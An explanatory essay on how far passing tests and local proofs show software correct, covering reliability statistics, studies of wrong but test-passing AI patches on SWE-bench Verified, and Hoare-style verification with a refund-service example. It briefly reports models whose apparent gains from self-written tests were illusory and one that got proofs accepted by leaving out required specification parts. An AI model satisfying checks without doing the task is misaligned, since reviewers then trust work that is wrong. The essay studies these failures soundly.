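A test run can also mislead when the tests don't match real use. Suppose 3% of real refunds are on payments the company has already partly refunded, but every test starts with a fresh payment. The program could get all of those refunds wrong and still pass all 300 tests, plus ten thousand more on fresh payments. The company would then have 300 failures a day, three times the supposed limit.

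A company could meet the assumptions better if its staff had been making refunds by hand. It could draw a random sample of past requests, run them through the new code with each payment's history in place, and compare the results with what the staff did. The sample would have to be new to the agent, because once the agent has edited the code to make a failing test pass, the same tests are no longer an independent sample. Even a good sample covers only past requests, and customers may behave differently once they can request refunds themselves.

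### Adding what the reviewer already believed

A 95% limit of 1% means that a program with a failure rate above 1% would have passed the whole run less than 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 1%. To get that probability, the reviewer has to include what they believed about the program before the tests, which statisticians call a prior. Miller, Morell and colleagues (1992), in *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures*, give formulas that combine a prior with the results of random tests and information about which inputs occur in use.

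In a simple version of this Bayesian calculation, the reviewer starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n passes, the expected failure rate is 1/(n + 2). For 300 passes that is 0.33%, or 33 failed refunds a day, and there is now a 95% probability that the rate is below about 1%. The limit is almost the same as before, but the starting assumption is odd, since few people would think a payment service is as likely to fail nine times out of ten as once in a thousand.

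A more realistic prior can change the result a lot. Suppose half of this agent's changes are correct and the other half get one request in 200 wrong. A wrong change would pass 300 random tests 22% of the time, so a pass is good evidence that the change is correct, raising the probability from 50% to 82%. If the wrong changes instead failed on only one request in 10,000, they would pass 97% of the time, and a pass would be almost no evidence, raising the probability only to 51%.

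These starting numbers are hard to set, and there is a literature on how to do it. *Quantifying parameters for Bayesian prior assumptions when estimating the probability of failure*, for example, builds on Miller's method. It is better to base the numbers on a record of how similar changes by similar agents turned out than on the reviewer's general impression of the agent.

### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

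Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate tenfold takes ten times as many passing tests. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered software that controls aircraft or nuclear reactors and may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Software that just met this requirement would fail about once every ten billion hours, so a tester would wait 1,141,550 years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

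They also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to measure how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs and assume the trend will continue. In an experiment they cite, one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% over a series of fixes. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

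The other shortcut is to have several separately written programs vote on each result. Voting would achieve very low failure rates if the programs failed independently, but the missile experiments showed that they often don't. Butler and Finelli add that testing could not establish independence at such low failure rates. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the programs were independent, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal a single joint failure, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the programs were independent.

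Refunds are much easier to test than flight control. The company doesn't need a one-in-a-billion failure rate, and a computer can process test refunds much faster than customers request them. At a tenth of a second each, three million tests would take about three and a half days, and if all passed, they would put an upper limit of one in a million on the failure rate. Butler and Finelli agree that testing can work for slow systems that a computer can test quickly. The harder problem is drawing three million realistic refund requests and knowing the right result for each.

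### Testing at random or by kind of input

Programmers usually divide the possible inputs into kinds, such as full refunds, partial refunds and refunds that exceed the payment, and test one or two of each. This is called partition testing. Hamlet and Taylor, following an earlier comparison by Joe Duran and Simeon Ntafos, found that it usually has only a small advantage over the same number of random tests at finding failures, even though it uses what the tester knows about the program.

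Their simplest model shows why. Suppose there are 50 kinds of request, all equally common, and one request in 1,000 fails. To favour partition testing as much as possible, suppose also that all the failures are of one kind. Requests of that kind then fail 5% of the time, so testing each kind once has a 5% chance of finding a failure, compared with 4.9% for 50 random tests. Partition testing has a large advantage only if the kinds are so narrow that one of them consists mostly of failures. With 1,000 kinds, one test of each would be certain to find a failure, while 1,000 random tests would have about a 63% chance.

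Hamlet and Taylor also varied the more realistic model that Duran and Ntafos had used, and random testing was always at least 80% as effective as choosing tests by kind of input. In one case, 32 random tests did as well as 25 tests chosen by kind. They concluded that if a program passes one test for each of 100 kinds of input, a tester can be highly confident only that its failure rate is below about 1 in 25, and only if the tests are about as good as random ones. To be 99% confident that the program fails less than once in a million runs, a tester would need about 4.6 million passes on randomly drawn inputs.

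They saw random testing mainly as a standard of comparison and didn't recommend that everyone switch to it. They considered partition testing essential for finding steps a programmer left out and for preventing rare catastrophes. They also suggested putting more tests where failures are likely, such as in code that has failed before, was changed late, or makes its designer uneasy.

One reply to their comparison is that partition testing is never worse than random testing if the number of tests of each kind is proportional to how often that kind occurs. Suppose 80% of refunds are full and 20% are partial, and 1% of all refunds fail. If all the failures are partial refunds, those fail 5% of the time; if all are full refunds, those fail 1.25% of the time. The chances of finding at least one failure with 100 tests are:

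| Tests | If partial refunds fail | If full refunds fail |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 63% | 63% |
| 80 full, 20 partial | 64% | 63% |
| 50 full, 50 partial | 92% | 47% |

The proportional split does about as well as random testing in this example. Testing more partial refunds helps a lot if the tester is right to suspect them, and hurts if the errors are in full refunds.

Another reply is that choosing tests systematically takes time. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* considers an ideal systematic method in which every test reveals something new about where the program works or fails. Even that method can become less efficient than random testing if choosing each test takes too long. The time matters less if an agent can write hundreds of tests quickly, but somebody still has to check their expected results.

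### How many conditions does it take to trigger a fault?

Another way to choose tests is to cover combinations of conditions. With 20 inputs that can each take 10 values, there are 10^20 combinations, which is far too many to test. But if every fault depends on only a few inputs, a tester can cover the combinations of just that many inputs instead. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) investigated how many conditions must combine to trigger real faults, analysing 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and comparing them with earlier studies of other software.

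NIST's *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a 2010 guide from the US standards agency, reports that 67% of the failures in the NASA system needed just one particular input value, 93% needed at most two together, and 98% needed at most three. Kuhn and colleagues report that testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws in 109 medical device recalls. More than 70% of the failures in a web browser and a web server needed only one or two conditions, and no failure in any of these systems needed more than six.

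These numbers are encouraging because one test can cover many combinations at once. A test that sets 20 inputs covers 190 pairs of values, and one tool could cover all the pairs in the example above with 180 tests. Larger combinations need more tests, and Kuhn and colleagues estimate that covering every combination of four values might take 20,000. Tests designed to cover combinations also need fewer runs than random ones. For 10 inputs with four values each, NIST's guide reports that 151 designed tests cover every combination of three values, while random testing needs more than 900.

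Many test collections are not designed this way. Someone testing refunds might naturally start with an ordinary one and change one thing at a time, first the currency, then the card type, then the amount. Such tests can include every value and still miss every fault that needs two unusual values together. In the NASA system, about a third of the failures needed at least two conditions. Some faults need three. A refund might go wrong only if it is partial, in a foreign currency, and on a payment with an earlier refund, because the program rounds the remaining balance twice. Tests that cover all pairs aren't guaranteed to include this combination.

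A fault that needs only one condition can still be hard to find, because the tester has to think of trying that condition. Kuhn and colleagues mention the warship USS Yorktown, where a zero in one database field caused a division by zero that disabled the ship's network. Most real inputs also have far more than 10 possible values, so testers group the values and assume that all values in a group behave alike. If "partial refund" is one group, tests of every combination of groups can miss a fault that affects only refunds of less than a dollar.

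The figures probably make faults look somewhat simpler than they are, because they come from failures that people noticed and understood well enough to report. People are less likely to do that for a fault that needs seven conditions. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls had enough detail for Kuhn and colleagues to use. NIST still recommends covering combinations of four to six values for strong assurance, but its page *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* says there is "no guarantee of finding all defects".

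Kuhn and colleagues also warn that this approach may work less well for software that depends on the order of events. Suppose two employees each refund 60 on the same payment of 100 at the same moment. Both requests read the remaining balance as 100, both pass the check in `can_refund`, and the customer receives 120. Tests that run one refund at a time will not reveal this error, whatever combinations of amount, currency and card they cover.

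## How often AI-written changes that pass their tests are wrong

Three groups of researchers applied stricter checks to AI-written changes that had passed their tests on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, to measure how often the tests miss errors. The share of changes that failed ranged from 8% to about half, mostly because the groups defined failure differently.

### How the benchmark grades a patch

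Each of the 500 tasks comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives an issue, which is a written bug report or feature request, and a copy of the project from before the developers resolved the issue. It returns a patch, a set of edits meant to resolve the issue. The developers had resolved it with their own patch, the official fix, and had changed some test files in the same pull request.

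The benchmark copies those test files into the agent's version of the project and runs them. At least one test fails on the old code and passes with the official fix, so it checks that the issue is gone. Other tests pass with or without the official fix, and should also pass with the agent's changes. If all the tests pass, the benchmark counts the issue as solved. Researchers call such a patch "plausible" because it passes the tests but may still be incorrect.

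This procedure runs only the test files that the developers changed for that one fix, so a patch can break behavior that other test files cover and still count as a solution. *RoboBugBench* (2026) points out that the 93 developers who screened the tasks checked only whether the tests wrongly reject a valid patch, not whether they accept a wrong one.

### Comparing patches with the official fix

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined all 877 plausible patches, meaning those that passed the tests for their issue, from three agents (CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands). They first ran every test file in each project. They ignored failures that concerned only coding conventions, such as trailing spaces, and repeated the relevant tests 20 times to exclude those with inconsistent results. After these exclusions, 68 patches (7.8%)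 failed a test that the official fix passes. One of these patches was meant to make Django encode session data in an older format, but it failed a test of Django's existing function for decoding that format, apparently because the encoding and decoding no longer matched.

A reviewer can catch errors like these by running all of a project's existing tests. To look for errors those tests miss, Wang and colleagues built a tool called PatchDiff. It traces how the project's tests reach the edited code and picks up to ten functions close to the edit. It then gives a language model both patches and has the model write tests of those functions that pass with one patch and fail with the other. PatchDiff found such a test for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. Of those 260 patches, 215 had passed all the developers' own tests.

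One of the 260 was CodeStory's patch for sympy-22714, an issue in the algebra library SymPy. SymPy normally works out an expression as soon as someone enters it, but users can switch this evaluation off. With evaluation off, creating the point (1, 2) crashed with a message that imaginary coordinates are not permitted, although both coordinates are ordinary numbers. Slightly simplified, the code for this check was:

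```
# Original
if any(im(c) for c in coords): raise ValueError

# AI patch
if evaluate and any(im(c) for c in coords): raise ValueError

# Official fix
if any(im(c).is_zero is False for c in coords): raise ValueError
```

`im(c)` is the imaginary part of a coordinate. For a real number it is normally 0, which Python treats as false, so the check raises no error. With evaluation off, SymPy leaves `im(c)` as an unevaluated expression, which Python treats as true whatever the coordinate is. The official fix explicitly checks whether the imaginary part is nonzero. The AI patch skips the check whenever evaluation is off. This removes the crash and passes the benchmark's tests, but SymPy then accepts points that do have imaginary coordinates.

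The edited lines show that the AI patch skips a check, but not that skipping it is a mistake. A reviewer could reasonably think that SymPy shouldn't check values at all while evaluation is off. To recognize the fault, the reviewer needs to know what `im` returns when evaluation is off, and `im` is defined in code that the patch doesn't touch. Wang and colleagues had the official fix to compare with and still had to read the definitions of `im` and `is_zero` before they could judge the patch. PatchDiff's test makes the fault obvious by creating `Point2D(I, 1, evaluate=False)`, where `I` is the imaginary unit. The official fix raises an error and the AI patch doesn't.

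### When is a difference an error?

Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 differing patches by hand, using the issue, the test results and the official fix. They found that 22 (28.6%) were certainly wrong and 4 were correct, but they could not decide about the other 51.

Eleven of the 22 wrong patches resolved the issue but broke something else, as in the SymPy example. Six resolved it only for some inputs, three did damage through edits unrelated to the issue, and two contained plain coding mistakes, such as using an error type that the code had not defined.

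The undecided patches mostly differed from the official fix in ways that the issue didn't cover. In one case, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed when users tried to save a figure, because the figure's canvas, one of its components, could not be saved. The AI patch left the canvas empty when someone reloaded the figure, while the official fix kept it available, and nobody had asked for either behavior. Even experienced developers disagree about such cases. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which five professional developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118.

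Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of the 877 plausible patches are wrong. Of the 77 differing patches they sampled, 22 were wrong, which scales to about 74 of all 260. Another 23 patches failed the developers' tests although PatchDiff found no difference, for a total of about 97. Sampling error alone could put the estimate anywhere from about 8% to 14%. The estimate also counts every undecided patch as correct, and would be 31% if they were all wrong. Neither the 11% nor the 31% includes errors that both the developers' tests and PatchDiff missed.

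Wang and colleagues also sorted the 77 patches by how they differed from the official fix:

| How the AI patch differed | Patches |
|---|---|
| It made the same change in behaviour, but in a way that gave different results | 36 |
| It also changed some behaviour that the official fix left alone | 21 |
| It had no change in behaviour in common with the official fix | 16 |
| It left out a change that the official fix made | 4 |

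Agents added things far more often than they left things out. Of the 21 patches with additions, 13 handled extra situations, for example with a special case or another safety check. That can make a program more robust, but faulty additions accounted for 8 of the 22 wrong patches. Additions are relatively easy to review because they appear in the edited lines, where a reviewer can check which part of the request each one serves. Omissions are harder to notice because they don't appear there. In another Matplotlib task, for example, the agent stopped an unnecessary warning in one function but not in a second one that the official fix also changed.

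### Strengthening the tests

Yu and colleagues' SWE-ABS study, the source of the earlier Django password example, covered many more patches. It ran stronger tests on 11,041 plausible patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on the benchmark's public leaderboard as of December 31, 2025.

In the first stage of writing those tests, a language model was given the issue, the official fix and its tests, and wrote more tests. It then loosened any that required incidental details of the official fix. Next, a program found the nearby lines that affect the edited lines or depend on them (program slicing). If an agent had edited the line in `refund` that calculates `remaining`, the slice would include an earlier line that looks up previous refunds and a later one that compares the amount with `remaining`. The model then wrote tests for any lines in the slice that no test had run.

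In the second stage, described earlier, Yu and colleagues had a model write plausible but wrong versions of each fix, then added tests to reject the ones that passed. This helped much more than adding tests for unrun lines. The model's initial tests exposed at least one bad patch on 190 of the 500 tasks. Tests for unrun lines raised that to 198, and the second stage raised it to 251.

Of the 11,041 patches, 2,184 (19.78%) failed the final tests. The leading agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. The harder tasks in SWE-Bench Pro don't seem to have better tests. Agents score much lower on that benchmark, and on a sample of 150 of its tasks, their scores fell by an average of about 16 percentage points, compared with 15 on SWE-bench Verified.

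The number of errors researchers find also depends on how thorough their tests are. UTBoost, an earlier attempt to strengthen the same benchmark with AI-written tests, rejected only 105 of these 11,041 patches. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the patches their own tests rejected and attributed 47 of the failures to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but missed others.

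The rejected patches were concentrated on certain tasks. Each task had about 22 plausible patches on average, so if one in five had been rejected at random, nearly every task would have had at least one rejected patch, but only half did. Agents may tend to make the same mistakes, as they did in the missile experiment. But an unfair test would produce the same pattern, because it would reject every patch based on the same reasonable choice.

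### Do tests built from the official fix overstate the errors?

Yu and colleagues checked for this risk by inspecting the new tests for all 500 tasks, and found 53 tasks with tests that demanded something specific to the official fix. They repaired or removed those tests before calculating the 19.78%. If they had instead left out the 53 tasks, the tests would have rejected 1,683 patches, or 15% of the total. Yu and colleagues describe 53 out of 500 as a false rejection rate of 10.6%, but Wu and colleagues note that this is the share of tasks with a bad test, which may be quite different from the share of good patches rejected.

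Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, checked the repaired tests more closely because they needed reliable verdicts to test AI reviewers. Using written rules, they rejudged 90 plausible Django patches, of which the SWE-ABS tests had rejected 60 and accepted 30. Eight of the 60 rejected patches were correct. Seven of these had failed a test that checked a detail the issue never specified, such as the name of a helper function, and the eighth had failed a faulty test. Three of the 30 accepted patches were wrong because they didn't handle some input that the official fix did, and no test tried that input.

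These corrections are fairly small and partly cancel out. There is more doubt about the 55 patches that Shen and colleagues ultimately counted as wrong. For 32 of them, the issue may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks. An AI model made that judgement, and it isn't clear that all 32 should count as correct, since a patch can break something important that the issue doesn't mention. The SymPy issue, for example, didn't require the agent to keep rejecting imaginary coordinates. By Shen and colleagues' count, the SWE-ABS tests reject 16.7% of all plausible Django patches. If only about two in five of those break a clear requirement, the error rate counting only such patches is closer to 7%.

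Another way to avoid favouring the official fix is to hide it from the judge. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), language models from two families judged patches that had passed their tests, without seeing the tests or the official fix. A patch counted as wrong only if the models supplied a script that demonstrated the error when run. This procedure confirmed 484 wrong patches. Models from both families judged another 172 patches wrong, but no script proved it, so the procedure probably misses some real errors.

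### What maintainers would merge

In March 2026, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 AI-written patches and say whether they would merge them. Most of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. They covered 95 tasks and came from five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch.

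People don't apply their standards consistently, so METR mixed in 47 fixes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of these. METR therefore divided the AI patches' scores by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches merged gets an adjusted score of 50%. According to LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), the maintainers rejected between half and two-thirds of each model's passing patches before this adjustment. METR concludes that roughly half would not have been merged after the adjustment, but the averages it reports imply about 42%.

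The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as likely to turn down a good AI patch as a good human one. That is hard to verify, and the maintainers may have recognized some official fixes, which were already part of their projects. But inconsistency over small matters can't be the whole explanation. METR also asked maintainers how close each patch was to being mergeable, and counted it as a success if they thought it was more than 80% of the way there. About 85% of the official fixes met this easier standard, but the models' scores were still only about half their benchmark scores.

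A rejected patch may still do exactly what the issue requires. The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection, and for many patches it was code quality, such as wordy code or a failure to follow the project's conventions. Here, a patch counts as wrong only if it didn't resolve the issue properly or broke other code. METR's chart of the reasons doesn't give an exact figure for such errors, but The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. The problems also varied by model. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many patches went from failing the tests to passing them with poor code quality, and GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models.

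A software executive interviewed by LeadDev noted that the maintainers rarely rejected a patch for breaking other code. This seems at odds with Wang and colleagues' sample, where half the wrong patches broke other code. The maintainers may have missed such faults because they were reading patches in old versions of their projects, without the automatic tests they normally rely on, and faults like the one in SymPy are hard to find by reading. If so, the study overstates errors by including matters of style but also misses some broken code.

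### Comparing the rates

| What counted as a failure | Agents or models | Share of plausible patches |
|---|---|---|
| Failing any of the developers' tests that the official fix passes | CodeStory, Learn-by-interact, OpenHands | 7.8% |
| Being wrong in the judgement of researchers, with doubtful cases counted as correct | The same three agents | About 11% (estimate) |
| Failing new tests written with the help of the official fix | The 30 leading agents at the end of 2025 | 19.8% |
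| Behaving differently from the official fix in at least one test | CodeStory, Learn-by-interact, OpenHands | 29.6% |
| Being unfit to merge, in a maintainer's opinion | Five models, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Roughly half, after adjustment |

The three figures other than the 29.6% and METR's figure of one half are roughly error rates, and they suggest that between one in thirteen and one in five plausible patches were wrong. The true share could be outside that range, because it depends on how one judges behaviour that isn't specified in the issue.

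Some published figures sound far worse because they count tasks instead of patches. *RoboBugBench* cites a finding that 77% of SWE-bench Verified tasks have at least one wrong patch that passes the tests. The rate per patch, which is what a reviewer judging a single patch needs, could be much lower. For example, if a task has 20 patches that pass the tests and each independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, there is an 88% chance that at least one is wrong.

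Older automatic program-repair tools did much worse than any of these agents. Wang and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which only 11 of 84 patches that passed the tests for Java programs were correct.

### Newer models and larger changes

None of the three studies includes a model released in the second half of 2026, and as of early December nobody seems to have published a comparable study that does. The patches that Shen and colleagues rechecked also came from earlier agents. Newer models solve more tasks, but the share of their passing patches that is wrong could still move either way. It falls if a better model turns failing patches into correct ones, and rises if it turns them into wrong ones that pass the tests.

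OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) gave two reasons for abandoning the benchmark: flawed tests, and models having seen some of the tasks or their solutions in training. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later estimated that 30% of its tasks were broken. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (October 2026), a revised edition, repaired or removed 480 tasks, or 66%, because of weak tests and other defects.

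Even carefully written tests can accept incomplete work. *Veritas* (2026) examined DeepSWE, a benchmark with tests written by hand to accept any implementation that provides the requested feature. The researchers removed one block of edits at a time from each task's official solution and ran the tests on what was left. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of these incomplete solutions got full marks. Some of the missing blocks may not have mattered much, but an agent that left out an important one could have passed in the same way.

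Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has tried to build maintainers' standards into a benchmark called FrontierCode. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its tasks and defined what they would be willing to merge. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports a false positive rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a submission to the current version scores zero if it fails any criterion marked as a blocker.

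The refund change is also much larger than the patches in these studies. Epoch AI reports that about 90% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, and the official fixes in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average. A change to 40 functions has many more places for errors, so it is probably riskier, but the studies didn't measure how much the error rate grows with size.

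The tests in these studies also came from the projects' developers, whereas a reviewer often has only AI-written tests. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment with 449 tasks that measured the difference. Among patches that passed AI-written tests, 22% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 33% of GPT-4o's failed the benchmark's own hidden tests. When the models could use the AI-written tests to revise their patches, 22 more patches from each model passed those tests. But the number of these passing patches that failed the hidden tests also rose, by 14 for Claude and 13 for GPT-4o, so more than half of each model's apparent improvement was not real.

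## When checks of separate parts guarantee the whole

Some wrong changes pass their tests, so reviewers have good reason to read the code as well. A large change is too much to take in all at once, so they read it one function at a time. Under certain conditions, checking each part separately proves that the whole program is correct for every possible input, which tests can almost never do.

The lecture slides *Software Specification* quote Alan Turing's advice from June 1949 that a programmer should make "a number of definite assertions which can be checked individually", from which the correctness of the whole program easily follows.

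### Proving a loop correct

Floyd's *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (1967) turned this into a method. He attached a statement to every point between one command and the next. For each command, someone checks that if the statement before it is true when the command starts, the statement after it is true when the command finishes. If every command passes and the opening statement is true, then every statement is true whenever the program reaches it, however many steps it has run.

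Two years later, Tony Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* gave the method the form people use today. A precondition P is a statement that must be true before a piece of code C runs, and a postcondition Q is one that will be true afterwards. Programmers now write the combination as {P} C {Q}.

Suppose the payment service adds up the earlier refunds on a payment like this, where `refunds` is a list of `n` amounts:

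```
total = 0
i = 0
while i < n:
    total = total + refunds[i]
    i = i + 1
```

The desired postcondition is that `total` equals the sum of all `n` refunds. (Floyd's own first example was a program that adds up a list of numbers.) The loop may run any number of times, so the proof needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true each time the program reaches the `while` line. This one works: `total` is the sum of the first `i` refunds, and `i` is between 0 and `n`. There are three things to check:

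- The invariant is true at the start. Both `total` and `i` are 0, and the sum of the first zero refunds is 0.
- Each pass through the loop keeps it true. Python counts from 0, so `refunds[i]` is the next refund after the first `i`. Line 4 adds it to `total`, and line 5 raises `i` to match. The loop only runs if `i` is less than `n`, so `i` can't go past `n`.
- It gives the right result at the end. The loop stops when `i` is no longer less than `n`. Since `i` is also never more than `n`, it must equal `n`, and `total` is the sum of all the refunds.

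Hoare's rule for assignments makes the middle check almost mechanical. For a statement to be true after `x = e`, the same statement with `e` in place of `x` must be true before it. Write S(i) for the sum of the first i refunds, and work backwards from the end of the loop:

- After line 5, we want total = S(i).
- Before line 5, we therefore need total = S(i + 1).
- Before line 4, we need total + refunds[i] = S(i + 1).

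S(i + 1) is just S(i) + refunds[i], so the last requirement comes down to total = S(i), which the invariant already states.

This proves that `total` is right if the loop ends. Hoare pointed out that his rules don't prove that the loop ends. A loop that runs forever satisfies every postcondition, because it never finishes with a wrong result. Floyd proved that a program ends by finding a quantity that decreases at every step and can't decrease forever. Here that quantity is `n - i`, which falls by one on each pass and never goes below zero.

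The proof covers lists of every length and required no test runs, but it assumes ordinary arithmetic. Hoare noted that computers differ in how they handle numbers that get too large. Python's whole numbers can grow as needed, but in some other languages a total in cents might wrap round to a negative number once it passes about $21 million.

### What the proof depends on

Someone has to check every obligation. Suppose line 5 were `i = i + 2`, so the loop skipped every other refund. The invariant would still be true at the start and still imply the right result at the end. Only the check on each pass would fail, so a reader who left out that check would accept the loop.

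The statements also have to imply the property that people want. If all refunds are positive, "`total` is never negative" is a valid loop invariant, but it also holds for the loop that skips every other refund. The local invariants that reviewers check are often true and easy to confirm but too weak to rule out the errors that matter.

When two pieces of code run in sequence, the first must guarantee at least what the second needs. Hoare's rule of composition says that if {P} A {R} and {R} B {Q}, then {P} A; B {Q}. After the loop, the payment service might calculate `remaining = payment.amount - total`, which is correct only if `total` includes every refund on the payment. The loop guarantees only that `total` includes everything in `refunds`. If that list leaves out refunds the bank is still processing, as in the earlier example, `remaining` will be too high. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025),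 in *Local Success Does Not Compose*, found this kind of gap in contracts (preconditions and postconditions) written by AI models. A postcondition that was slightly too weak could make proofs fail all along a chain of functions, even though each contract looked reasonable.

Finally, nothing else may change the variables between statements. If another part of the program can add to `refunds` while the loop runs, the proof no longer applies.

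In *Local Reasoning Can Help Prove Correctness*, Teodorescu and Parent (2025) extend the argument to a whole program. Suppose each function does what its description says, provided that the functions it calls do what theirs say. Suppose also that no function calls itself, directly or through other functions. Then the whole program does what the description of its top-level function says. The proof starts with the functions that call no others and works upwards.

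They give an example of what can go wrong with circular calls:

```
def f(): return g()    # returns 2
def g(): return f()    # returns 2
```

Each function is right if the other is, but neither ever returns anything. Banning all circular calls is stricter than necessary. A function can safely call itself if each call gets a smaller problem, for the same reason that the refund loop ends. A more serious limitation is that the theorem covers only what somebody put into the descriptions, and Teodorescu and Parent acknowledge that teams seldom know all of a program's requirements.

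### Debiting cents and crediting dollars

Suppose the agent writes `refund` and `debit` and uses `credit`, an existing function that the company wrote to add gift vouchers to customers' accounts. All accounts store balances in cents.

```
def debit(account, amount):      # amount in cents
    if not 0 < amount <= account.balance: raise ValueError
    account.balance = account.balance - amount

def credit(account, amount):     # amount in whole dollars
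    if amount <= 0: raise ValueError
    account.balance = account.balance + 100 * amount

def refund(merchant, customer, amount):
    debit(merchant, amount)
    credit(customer, amount)
```

Both `debit` and `credit` keep their local invariants, accepting only positive amounts and never making a balance negative. A reviewer who reads them one at a time will find nothing wrong. But a refund of 3,000 cents takes $30 from the merchant and gives the customer $3,000, because `debit` treats the amount as cents and `credit` treats it as dollars. This is a relational error, in which two pieces of code each look right alone but are inconsistent with each other.

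A refund should only move money, so the total of all balances should stay the same. Trying to prove this exposes the error. The debit changes the total by −amount and the credit changes it by +100 × amount, so the refund changes it by 99 × amount. That is zero only if the amount is zero, and both functions reject a zero amount. The proof therefore fails for every refund the program allows.

The missing condition concerns the interface between the two functions:

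cents debited = 100 × dollars credited

The condition belongs to `refund`, because `debit` and `credit` each deal with only one of the two amounts. `refund` passes the same number to both, so the condition becomes amount = 100 × amount.

An agent that learned of the error might change the last line to `credit(customer, amount // 100)`, which divides by 100 and drops any remainder. This works for $30 and any other whole-dollar refund, so it could pass many tests. But a refund of $30.50 would take 3,050 cents from the merchant and give the customer only 3,000. For a refund of 50 cents, `debit` would take the money, then `credit` would receive an amount of 0 and stop with an error. The interface condition rules out both failures because it requires amount = 100 × (amount // 100), which is true only for whole dollars. The simplest correct solution is a version of `credit` that takes cents.

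AI models also have more trouble with the connections between functions than with the functions themselves. *CodeWalk* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026) chained Rust functions that already had proofs, so that each one's output went into the next. The researchers removed the postconditions and the notes that guide the proof, then asked models to fill them in so that Verus, an automatic proof checker, would accept the whole chain. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded with 94% of single functions, 69% of chains of two and 35% of chains of three. If its failures on each function had been independent, it would have completed 83% of the chains of three.

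No model completed any of the 100 chains of ten. In 19 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol produced a program that Verus accepted, but the model had left out required parts of the specification and so proved something simpler than the task.

Fang and colleagues found a similar effect with bug fixes. GPT-5.6 Sol fixed every bug when given one at a time, but when given three at once whose official fixes overlapped, it fixed all three only 79% of the time. Part of the drop may be because the model was given only the failing tests and wasn't told how many bugs there were. Models can still do well on proofs about larger programs. In *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), which tests proofs about Rust systems software, the best success rate was 94%.

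### When every pair fits but the whole cannot

Anyone who looks at `debit`, `credit` and the call between them can see the cents-and-dollars error. Sometimes even checking every pair of parts isn't enough.

Suppose the payment service has three nightly jobs: paying out refunds, backing up the ledger and comparing the ledger with the bank's records. There are two time slots, early and late, and no two jobs may share a slot. Each job's slot is a variable with two possible values, and each variable must differ from the other two.

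Any two jobs can meet their rule by running in different slots. But if payouts run early, the backup has to run late, and the comparison with the bank needs a different slot from both, so it has nowhere to go. The same happens if payouts run late. Of the eight possible schedules, two put all three jobs in the same slot and break all three rules, while the other six put two jobs in the same slot and break one.

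A reviewer who asked of each pair, "Is there a schedule that suits both?" would correctly get a yes all three times. Checking all three pairs against one actual schedule would reveal the clash. The reviewer would miss it in the first case because the schedule can vary between checks, which can easily happen when each test sets up its own configuration. Floyd's method avoids this because the statement between two commands is the same in both checks and refers to the same variables at the same moment.

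If the backup and the comparison were allowed to share a slot, both could go in one slot and payouts in the other, which would satisfy the remaining two rules. More generally, suppose the rules connect the parts without forming a loop, and every value of a part has a compatible value in each connected part. Then one can start with any part and move along the connections, choosing a value for each part that fits the one before. If the rules form a loop, the last choice may be forced to conflict with the first.

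### Ignoring the rest of memory

The service might have a million accounts, and someone reading `credit` shouldn't have to think about all of them. It seems obvious that crediting one account leaves the others alone, but this is hard to prove in languages where two names can refer to the same piece of memory. Consider another way to write a refund, this time entirely in cents:

```
m = merchant.balance
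c = customer.balance
merchant.balance = m - amount
customer.balance = c + amount
```

With two different accounts, the total stays the same. But if a merchant refunds a purchase it made from its own shop, `merchant` and `customer` are the same account. If the balance is 100 and the refund is 30, the third line sets the balance to 70 and the fourth sets it to 130, so the total rises by 30.

Separation logic, an extension of Hoare's method, handles this. According to Peter O'Hearn's *Separation Logic* (2019), it reached maturity for non-concurrent programs in a 2001 paper he wrote with John Reynolds and Hongseok Yang. The logic's main addition is a kind of "and", written \*. P \* R means that memory splits into two parts that don't overlap, with P true of one and R true of the other. So "the merchant has m \* the customer has c" can be true only if the merchant and the customer have separate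 accounts, which is the precondition the four lines above need.

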